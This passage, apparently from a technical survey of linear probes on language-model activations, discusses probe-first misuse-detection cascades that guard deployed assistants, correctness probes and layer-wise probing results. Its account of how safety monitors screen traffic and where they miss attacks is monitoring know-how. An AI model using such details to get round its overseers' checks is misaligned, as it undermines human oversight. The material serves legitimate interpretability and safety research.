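If the second stage receives only what the first passes on, the cascade can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. For example, if the probe passes on 98% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. The probe therefore needs a very high true-positive rate, but it can have many more false positives than a detector that refuses requests by itself. In the 2026 system, the probe passed on about 110 times as much traffic as the system refused. Screening this loosely is much easier for a single direction than making the final decision at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

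The Gemini researchers set two thresholds on the score from their windowed attention probe. The probe decides cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends the rest to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone when Flash handled about 8% of cases (an appendix gives about 3%), although the confidence intervals overlap. At roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost, the combination already had a lower error than Flash. Because this probe is non-linear, the result doesn't show how well a cascade with a linear probe would do.

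A cascade avoids fewer language model calls when its first stage is uncertain more often. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes a cascade for finding psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, in which a linear classifier sends 27% of cases to a language model. The cascade had higher average precision and F1 than the language model alone, but lower recall.

#### Combining the scores

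A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage because the two detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took advantage of this by averaging the scores of the linear probe and the Haiku classifier. Fewer attacks succeeded against this combination than against either detector alone, and the combination also beat a pair of external classifiers combined. They chose the weights on the test data, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.

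Tillman and Mossing found no such benefit from combining a probe with the same model's answer margin. The combination did no better than the better of the two scores, both of which came from a single run in which the prompt asked about violence or harassment. A separately trained classifier probably adds more because it processes the text differently. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help the model's own answers either, and more examples tended to make them worse on these tasks.

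### Detectors in use

Anthropic tested its probe-first cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. For cases that reached the second stage, the final score weighted the probe at 55% and the Haiku classifier at 45%. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, compared with 0.036% for the earlier cascade without a probe, so the large saving in computation may have come with a few more refusals.

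Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its system would add about 1% in compute if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The company's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used only separate classifiers and added 23.7%.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the first stage screens the model's activations, and a classifier makes the final decision on anything that stage flags. Google has also put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini. Neither company has said whether these probes are linear.

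Developers have to recheck a probe whenever they update the model it was fitted to. Tsatsos found that harm probes trained on four base models ranked prompts about as well on two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model, even though the best direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The threshold is less reliable on new data. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. In a cascade, these false alarms don't immediately cause refusals, but they send more traffic to the second stage. If 30% of all traffic reached that stage instead of 5.5%, the total in the calculation above would rise from 0.055 to 0.30.

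## Probes that predict whether the model's answer is right

A correctness probe's label is whether the model answered correctly, so the same question can have different labels for different models. The probe also needs to be compared with an output score that indicates how likely the model's answer is to be right, rather than with the answer margin, which shows which answer the model prefers.

Token probabilities are an obvious predictor of whether a model's answer is right, since models are usually right more often when they assign their answer a probability of 0.95 than when they assign it 0.40. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

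Much of a model's success can be predicted from the questions alone, because some are harder than others. Nearly every model can name the capital of France, but few can name the runner-up in an obscure local election. A probe that only detects obscure questions will predict errors fairly well, but it doesn't measure anything specific to the model it was fitted to.

### Probes that read only the question

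Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether activations from before a model starts writing predict if its answer will be correct. They took the activation at the last token of each question from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. They fitted the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other kinds of question.

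They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with an "assessor", a logistic regression on text embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The assessor learns from the same labels as the probe but has no access to the model's activations. The table shows AUROCs for two of the six models:

| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Assessor | Stated confidence | Mistral 7B: probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
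|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training source) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.570 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.705 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.558 |
| Simple sums | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.782 | 0.493 | 0.617 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.525 |

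On TriviaQA, the assessor, a classifier that saw only the question, predicted errors better than the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better on new topics, beating both the assessor and stated confidence on cities and birth years for every model. Stated confidence was usually close to useless, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success at simple sums better than the probe did.

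On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. The same direction worked on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the low AUROC. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contain some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

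The signal was weak in the early layers, rose until about the middle of the network and then levelled off. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end. A probe trained on 160 questions was usable, and one trained on 2,560 worked as well as one trained on the full set of about 48,500.

Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", and the probe gave these questions the lowest scores, below those the model got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent the model's confidence. They also found that, among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's scored highest, so the probe may partly measure how famous a person is, and therefore how easy the question is. Any language model trained on similar text would have similar information about fame, so predicting correctness from another model would probably be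 a tougher baseline than predicting it from a text embedding.

### Another model's activations as a baseline

If a probe on Llama's activations predicts Gemma's mistakes as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations does, the signal probably has more to do with the question than with Gemma. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, again using the activation at the end of the question. They trained every probe to predict the target model's success and varied only which model the activations came from.

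On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over other models' activations. In an analysis that also included Qwen3-32B, their AUROC on factual questions, averaged over layers, differed from that of the best other model by between −0.014 and +0.021. Only Gemma's activations had a consistent lead, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting other models' errors, so they probably represent questions better in general.

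Ashuach and colleagues point out that this comparison could hide information specific to one model. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe on Llama can often predict Gemma's success just by predicting Llama's. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one model got right.

On these questions, a model's own activations did better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small, mostly between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and up to 0.08 at the best layer. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model's own activations had no advantage at any depth, and on GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, another model's activations usually did better. This contrast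 makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what the particular model has memorised, while success on a maths problem depends mostly on the problem.

On the factual questions where models disagreed, the published differences imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6, so its advantage over the outside probe doesn't make it accurate. The test is also harder on the outside probe, because when Llama is right and Gemma wrong, anything in Llama's activations that is specific to Llama's success counts against a correct prediction for Gemma. The result is good evidence that activations contain some model-specific information about facts, but on the full test sets this information improves predictions very little.

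Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer a reason why even the factual signal is limited. They divide false answers into those with no basis in what the model learned and those that come from a misleading association, as when a model names a country's most famous city as its capital. Activations for the first kind form separate clusters and are easy to detect. Activations for the second kind largely overlap with those for correct answers, because in both cases the model is recalling something it learned, so a probe that detects recall will miss these confident errors.

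The difficulty of a maths problem is easy to read from a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), probes' difficulty rankings of competition problems had a correlation of up to 0.88 with human ratings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes for human difficulty and for the model's own success rate on the same activations, taken before the model answered, and human difficulty was easier to predict. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, the probe for its success rate got worse, probably because more of the outcome then depended on reasoning that hadn't happened yet.

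### Conditional gain

A correctness probe can beat every single output score and still be redundant once those scores are combined. It can also be weaker than the outputs and still improve on them, if it makes different mistakes. Conditional gain measures what the activations add:

conditional gain = AUROC(outputs + activations) − AUROC(outputs)

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured error detection on two cybersecurity tasks. One was multiple choice. In the other, an open-answer task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its name and description. They counted an answer as an error if it contained a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue.

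Their unusually thorough output baseline used five sources: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a set of confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They fitted one logistic regression to each source and another to combine the five scores. To add the activations, they gave the combining regression a sixth score from a probe.

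| Task and model | Outputs | Activations | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. Qwen's gain on open answers rose to 0.004 when Li and colleagues probed a separate statement made from each catalogue number. Llama's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when they gave the baseline Llama's whole response. Llama tends to explain its choice, and the original baseline had ignored the explanation.

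The probe has its highest AUROCs on open answers, above 0.91, but adds least there, mainly because predictions from the outputs alone were already nearly perfect. They ranked only 1–3% of right–wrong pairs in the wrong order. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, since the same invented numbers can recur in the training and test data and a classifier can learn which ones are fake. Adding activations corrected a net 14% of the misordered pairs for both models, compared with 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama on multiple choice with the fuller baseline. In relative terms, the activations helped about equally on both tasks.

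A large gain can also result from a weak baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the other confidence signals, the conditional gain went up but the combined classifier got worse. Reporting the baseline's AUROC next to the gain is therefore important.

The baseline should include the question's difficulty as well as the model's outputs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and the probe read only the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, from answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. The activations raised the AUROC by 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When the baseline also included simple features of the question, such as the number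 of steps in the proof, the gain was 0.053, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

Kirin also fixed a technical error before the second calculation. The earlier method compressed 24,576 activation coordinates together with a handful of output features into a smaller set of numbers. In one dataset, the output features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" classifier was in effect the probe alone. Compressing only the activations, or combining final scores as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

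#### Controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, used partial correlation to separate a probe's signal from output confidence. Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities agree once a third has been taken into account. With p for the probe's score, e for the size of the model's error and c for its lack of confidence, the formula is

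r(p, e | c) = [r(p, e) − r(p, c) × r(e, c)] / √{[1 − r(p, c)²] × [1 − r(e, c)²]}

Suppose the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the error, and both correlate at 0.6 with the lack of confidence. The partial correlation between score and error, controlling for confidence, is then (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the probe's apparent signal.

Carmichael's results were similar. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for the highest token probability and the length of the activation vector, and to 0.211 after also controlling for the spread of the output probabilities. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the raw signal on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models.

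The "error" in this 60% figure is the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, so the figure does not measure how correctness probes perform on questions. Loss is high whenever the model gave the actual next token a low probability, which can happen because several continuations were reasonable. The loss and the confidence also come from the same output distribution, so a strong overlap is unsurprising.

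Carmichael applied the probes to question answering without retraining them. When the probe and the confidence score could each flag 20% of cases, the errors that only the probe flagged were 10.9–13.4% of all errors in seven of nine tests. These results don't show that the probe helps, because even a random score would flag some errors that the confidence score misses, and Carmichael didn't calculate how many for question answering. In the language-modelling test on GPT-2, a random score would have caught 13.0% of errors by the same measure.

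The choice of control can reverse the conclusion about a model. In Carmichael's study, Llama 3.2 3B had almost no signal left after controls, with a partial correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.26 for Qwen2.5 3B. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the same Llama model had by far the strongest correctness signal. Its probe beat classifiers based on the question's text by 25 percentage points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, while the PopQA lead was only 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests that Llama's stronger signal may come from Meta's training, which taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

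The two studies predict different things, which may be enough to explain why their results differ. But the second study controlled for the question, not for output confidence. If the probe on Llama mostly detects confidence that also appears in the model's token probabilities, both results could be right.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports this kind of overlap in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. Just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, probes explained 58% of the variance in its calibrated confidence. They predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the calibrated confidence itself.

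A probe might also pick up the model's own judgement of its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) describes a way to check for this. The researchers ask the model after each answer whether the answer is correct, then sort the answers into four groups by the model's judgement and by whether they are actually correct. The informative cases are right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right, because a probe that only follows the model's judgement will rank the wrong answers higher.

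### Ranking questions and ranking answers

Most studies calculate AUROC over the answers to all questions together. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, show how misleading this can be with an example of two questions, each answered ten times. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The overall AUROC is 0.9, even though right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

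Comparisons between answers to the same question have almost no influence on the overall AUROC. With N questions and the same number of answers to each, at most 1/N of the right–wrong pairs are two answers to the same question. For 1,000 questions, that is at most 0.1% of the pairs. Within-question AUROC uses only these pairs and averages the results across questions. Question difficulty can't help the probe there, since both answers in a pair are to the same question.

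Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured both on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B. They trained a linear probe on TriviaQA, at the last token before the final answer, and tested it on four sets of factual questions with ten sampled answers per question. On EntityQuestions, the probe for Qwen had an overall AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.812 for the model's stated confidence. The probe was also far better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.014 between its predicted probabilities and the actual share of right answers, compared with 0.529 for the stated confidence.

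Among answers to the same question, the probe's average AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Counting how often each answer appeared among the samples worked just as well. Using the probe to pick one answer per question did about as well as picking the most common answer. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer.

The model's token probabilities have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty on five reasoning models. In all 20 combinations, the measure ranked different questions better than it ranked different answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking of answers was close to chance. Signs of a hard question were present early in the response, while the weaker signs of a wrong answer were concentrated near the end.

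Kirin's logic experiment found a somewhat stronger signal within questions. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%). But a classifier based on word counts in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so this isn't evidence that the probe found anything beyond what the words show. The probe seems to have detected how quickly an answer reached its conclusion. Over all 237 pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and 52% otherwise. On GSM8K it was right in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

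Gekhman and colleagues also calculated their measure, K, by comparing answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain why their probes did better than the output scores. Their candidate lists included right answers that the model almost never writes, whereas Xi and colleagues ranked only answers that the model had produced.

### Detecting an error and predicting failure

Even an excellent error detector may fail to predict whether the final answer will be right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. The prompt included the answer to an earlier step, and in some versions the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. They tested four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

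Linear probes distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with AUROCs of at least 0.985. Holding out whole problems made almost no difference, and AUROCs stayed above 0.91 on a type of error absent from the probes' training data. But the same scores were only about as good as chance at predicting which corruptions would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

The activations may still contain information about failure. The probes were trained to detect corruption, and every prompt in the second test was corrupted, so a good detector should score them all highly whether or not the model goes on to fail. A fairer test would train a new probe on the final outcomes.

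The failure label is also odd because it counts a wrong final answer only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean versions, so most of the cases labeled non-failures were wrong answers too. A further experiment suggests the corrupted step often wasn't the main reason for wrong answers. When the researchers had the models redo that step, the probes flagged 32–39% of problems instead of 96–100%, but accuracy hardly improved.

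The result is still a useful warning for anyone monitoring a model that works in several steps. A probe that reliably detects a bad intermediate result can justify rechecking that step, but its score shouldn't be read as the probability that the final answer is wrong.

### When a correctness probe is worth using

Before the model answers, a system may have to decide whether to answer the question, pass it to a larger model or spend more computation on it. A probe that detects the question's difficulty is useful here, because the decision depends on difficulty. But the probe may be unnecessary if new questions resemble the labelled ones, since a text classifier is then likely to do as well, as it did on TriviaQA. The probe is more likely to be worth using when the questions are factual and their topics change. For word problems, it needs to be trained on examples of word problems.

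Token probabilities can also partly predict whether an answer is right, without any training. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to sample, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy and generated 82% fewer tokens than a simple majority vote over 256 samples, which reached 78.7%.

Once the model has given a single answer, the benefit of a probe depends on which signals from the output are already in use. A probe can be a large improvement over the model's stated confidence. If the system already combines token probabilities, repeated samples and the text of the answer, adding a probe is more likely to raise AUROC by a few hundredths, and by less when the outputs already identify nearly all the errors.

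When a model answers the same question several times, agreement between the answers is hard to improve on as a predictor of whether they are right. In Kirin's experiments, using a probe to withhold the 30% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. But once the model had finished several answers, adding the early probe to a baseline that included their agreement gave no measurable improvement. The probe still requires less computation, because it can give a score after one partial answer.

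Xi and colleagues used the probe's scores as training data, so the final system does not need to run the probe. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's own sampled responses with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited responses. On the three question sets not used for training, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Giving every answer to a question the probe's average score for that question reduced the gap slightly further, to 0.099.

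## What probe results show about where task information lies

By fitting a separate probe at every layer, researchers can plot how easy a label is to read at each depth. Alain and Bengio did this in 2016 for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 16 blocks, and each one adds an update to the features it receives, much as a transformer layer does. To keep the probes small, they averaged each feature channel over the whole image before fitting a linear classifier. The share of validation images that the probe got wrong fell with depth:

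| Probe placed after | Error |
|---|---|
| Input | 0.99 |
| Block 3 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 | 0.76 |
| Block 10 | 0.67 |
| Block 13 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 0.31 |

The last probe's error was close to the full model's. This is expected because ResNet-50's own final step is also a linear classifier on averaged features.

The averaging probably exaggerates the early errors. If Alain and Bengio averaged the input in the same way, the probe on the input had only three numbers per photograph, the average amounts of red, green and blue. The number of channels also doubles at blocks 4, 8 and 14, which gives the probe more features. These extra channels can't explain most of the decline in error, because the error hardly changed at block 4 (0.88 to 0.87) or block 8 (0.76 to 0.77).

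Probe error can fall from layer to layer even in an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights.

Depth curves can also reveal layers that contribute nothing to the task. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

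### Easier to read without more information

These curves seem to contradict the data-processing inequality, a theorem that rules out gaining information by processing a signal. If Y is the class of a photograph, X is the photograph, and h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two successive layers, then

I(Y; h₂) ≤ I(Y; h₁) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Block 16 therefore can't hold more information about the class than the pixels do.

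The explanation is that mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for an observer who can use only a limited set of classifiers, V:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any classifier in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same minimum for classifiers that don't see h. For a balanced yes/no label, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, then H_V(Y | h) is 0.15 bits and the usable information is 0.85 bits.

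Computation can increase usable information. When a label is the product of two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, a linear probe does no better than chance, so the usable information is 0 even though the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer writes the product into a third coordinate, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

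When the classifier family V includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which can only stay level or fall with depth. A curve of usable information by depth therefore shows where a particular kind of classifier can recover the label, and a more powerful classifier might have a differently shaped curve.

In a language model, the inequality applies to the activations at all token positions together but not to any single position, since attention can bring in information from the others. Many probes use the last token of the prompt, which is often the same formatting token for every question. Its embedding contains nothing about the question, so all task information at that position has to arrive through attention. A rising curve can mean that the information has arrived, that the layers have made it easier to read, or both.

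### Depth curves in language models

In language models, probes often do best somewhere between the middle and the end. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this for statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", each paired with a false version that differs only in the answer. They trained probes on 100,000 labels at the last token of each prompt, for seven sizes of Qwen2.5:

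| Parameters | Best layer | Depth | AUROC lost by using the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. The loss at the last layer is smaller in larger models, but so are the probes' errors in general.

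Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, trained probes to separate facts a model knows from facts it doesn't. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the model's sampled answers were right, and as unknown if the model never got it right in eight attempts. The probes' AUROC peaked at 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B (layer 16 of 32), 0.923 in Gemma 4 12B (layer 33 of 48) and 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B (layer 39 of 60). The curves were nearly flat after the middle of the network, so the exact position of the peak doesn't mean much.

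Other curves have different shapes. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), accuracy on factual queries peaked earlier, at 21–52% of depth in six models, and fell by 0.07 to 0.12 by the last layer. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write when solving maths problems. The error fell through the middle of the network and then stayed near 80 tokens. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on tasks about sentence meaning dipped in the middle layers and were usually best in the last few.

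The least consistent results come from *Detection Without Correction* (2026), where the best layer for detecting hallucinations ranged from 9% of the way through the network in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5 7B. In Pythia-410M it was the embedding layer, which contains no information about the context. The paper acknowledges that this may be due to an error in extracting the activations.

The block where probes do best can also be arbitrary if several blocks tie. On three datasets of ordinary text, Aiersilan's probes for Llama 3.1 8B did best at blocks 14 to 17. On a synthetic dataset the best block was 28, but it was one of several late blocks with an AUROC of 1.000.

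### Why the best layer varies

The depth at which a probe works best depends heavily on the label it predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested several labels on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B. A probe could detect early in the network whether a question was about events after the model's training cutoff. Right and wrong answers were easiest to distinguish near the middle. Refusals and wrong answers became steadily easier to distinguish with depth, reaching an AUROC of 0.944 at the deepest block.

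This order makes sense because the last layer's output at one position determines only the next token. Other positions don't use that output, since attention uses the activations that enter each layer. The last layer must represent whether the model is about to refuse, because the refusal begins with the next token, but it need not keep a label that doesn't affect the next token, even one that will matter later in the text.

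Wu and Wei's truth labels were probably of this kind, because their prompts contained a statement but didn't ask whether it was true. When the next token is the answer, the last layer must contain the information that determines the model's choice, so the best possible probe there can do at least as well as the answer margin.

A signal from an earlier layer can survive in the residual stream, but later updates can also cancel it or obscure it with unrelated variation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the way coordinates vary together changes gradually from layer to layer and often sharply at the last one. Software can add another difference, because for some models the last entry in the standard list of activations has already gone through the final normalisation and the others haven't.

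The amount of training data affects whether a probe does better with the last token alone or with many tokens. Wu and Wei compared a probe on the last token with one that learned how to weight the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, the last-token probe had the higher AUROC, by 0.028 to 0.065. With 10,000 labels, the weighted probe was ahead by 0.025 to 0.046. The earlier tokens held useful information, but the probe needed more examples to learn to use it.

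The same applies to layers. A probe that used every layer and token was up to 0.28 worse than the last-token probe when both were trained on 32 labels. With a million labels, it was 0.08 better on the smallest model but less than 0.005 better on the 32B and 72B models. In those large models, a linear probe on a single activation recovered nearly as much as the larger probe did from the whole network.

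### Reading layers through the model's own output

A fitted probe learns what to look for from labels. The logit lens instead applies the model's own final step to an earlier layer. The model's logits can be written in terms of the activation h at any layer:

logits = U · norm(h + all later updates)

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

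logits = U · norm(h)

The logit lens works only if a layer represents things in roughly the same way as the last layer does, and Belrose and colleagues found that it often doesn't. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had been given. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens consistently favoured certain words. At most layers, its average word probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

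Their tuned lens corrects each layer with a matrix A and a vector b:

logits = U · norm(Ah + b)

The tuned lens fits a correction, A and b, at each layer on general text so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every layer. A correction fitted at one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss.

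For a yes/no question, the logit lens, the tuned lens and a fitted probe each score a layer's activations along a single direction, apart from the normalisation. The logit lens uses u, the unembedding vector for YES minus the one for NO. The tuned lens uses Aᵀu, because u·(Ah) = (Aᵀu)·h, where h is the activation and A is the lens's learned matrix. The fitted probe uses w, which it learned from task labels.

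The tuned lens therefore measures how far the model's prediction has formed, whether or not that prediction is right. With Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, it would probably lean towards YES, as the model does. If a probe recovers the right answer at a layer where the tuned lens does not, the information is available there but isn't yet in the form the output will take, and it may never reach the output.

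Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most affected the tuned lens. These tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which suggests that the lens relies on features that the model uses.

### Why a probe's weights don't show where the signal is

Researchers often test whether a model uses information by changing the activation along the probe's direction. But a probe can put large weights on coordinates that contain no signal. In the earlier example, where one coordinate was signal plus noise and the other was the same noise alone, the best weights are (1, −1), so half of the weight is on the noise-only coordinate.

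Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations corrects this. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance v, the calculation is

(1 + v, v; v, v) × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

which points to the coordinate with the signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* made this calculation for 150 probes. The corrected direction was almost identical to the difference between the class means, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The uncorrected weights were far from it, with medians of 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5 7B.

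Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained one probe to predict whether a maths problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 across seven models, and they concluded that the models represent the two separately. They may be right, but the weights also include corrections for noise, so comparing the differences between class means would test this more directly.

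Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied which parts of a truth probe's direction affect the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and then by how strongly each affected the answer margin of Gemma 2 9B. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

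They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed between True and False. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Part of this difference comes from the selection method, because they chose the shared features for their effect on the margin. The gap was also smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2% against 8.5%).

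*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, removing parts of the network that affected only the probe's score never changed the model's top prediction, while removing parts that affected only the output always did.

### Removing a direction

The usual way to remove a direction is to subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The model then continues from h′. If it does much worse, researchers often conclude that it needed the information, and if nothing changes, that it didn't.

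Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose an activation contains the same yes/no value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. Whether the model fails depends on which copy its later layers read.

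Jiang found that the effect of removing one direction from a small network's activations varied across tasks. On a task about how deeply brackets are nested, the removal reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe on the altered activations was still perfectly accurate. Removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 5% on two other tasks: tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones, and keeping track of a series of permutations.

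A stricter test removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what is left, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. On the two tasks where removing a single direction had little effect, this reduced above-chance accuracy by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The networks therefore did depend on the information, although removing a single direction had suggested otherwise.

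The stricter test also has problems. In most of these networks, a new probe sometimes still beat chance after Jiang had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. A subspace that large also contains other information, so the test shows only that the network needs something in it. On the bracket task, removing even random subspaces of up to 100 dimensions seriously damaged performance.

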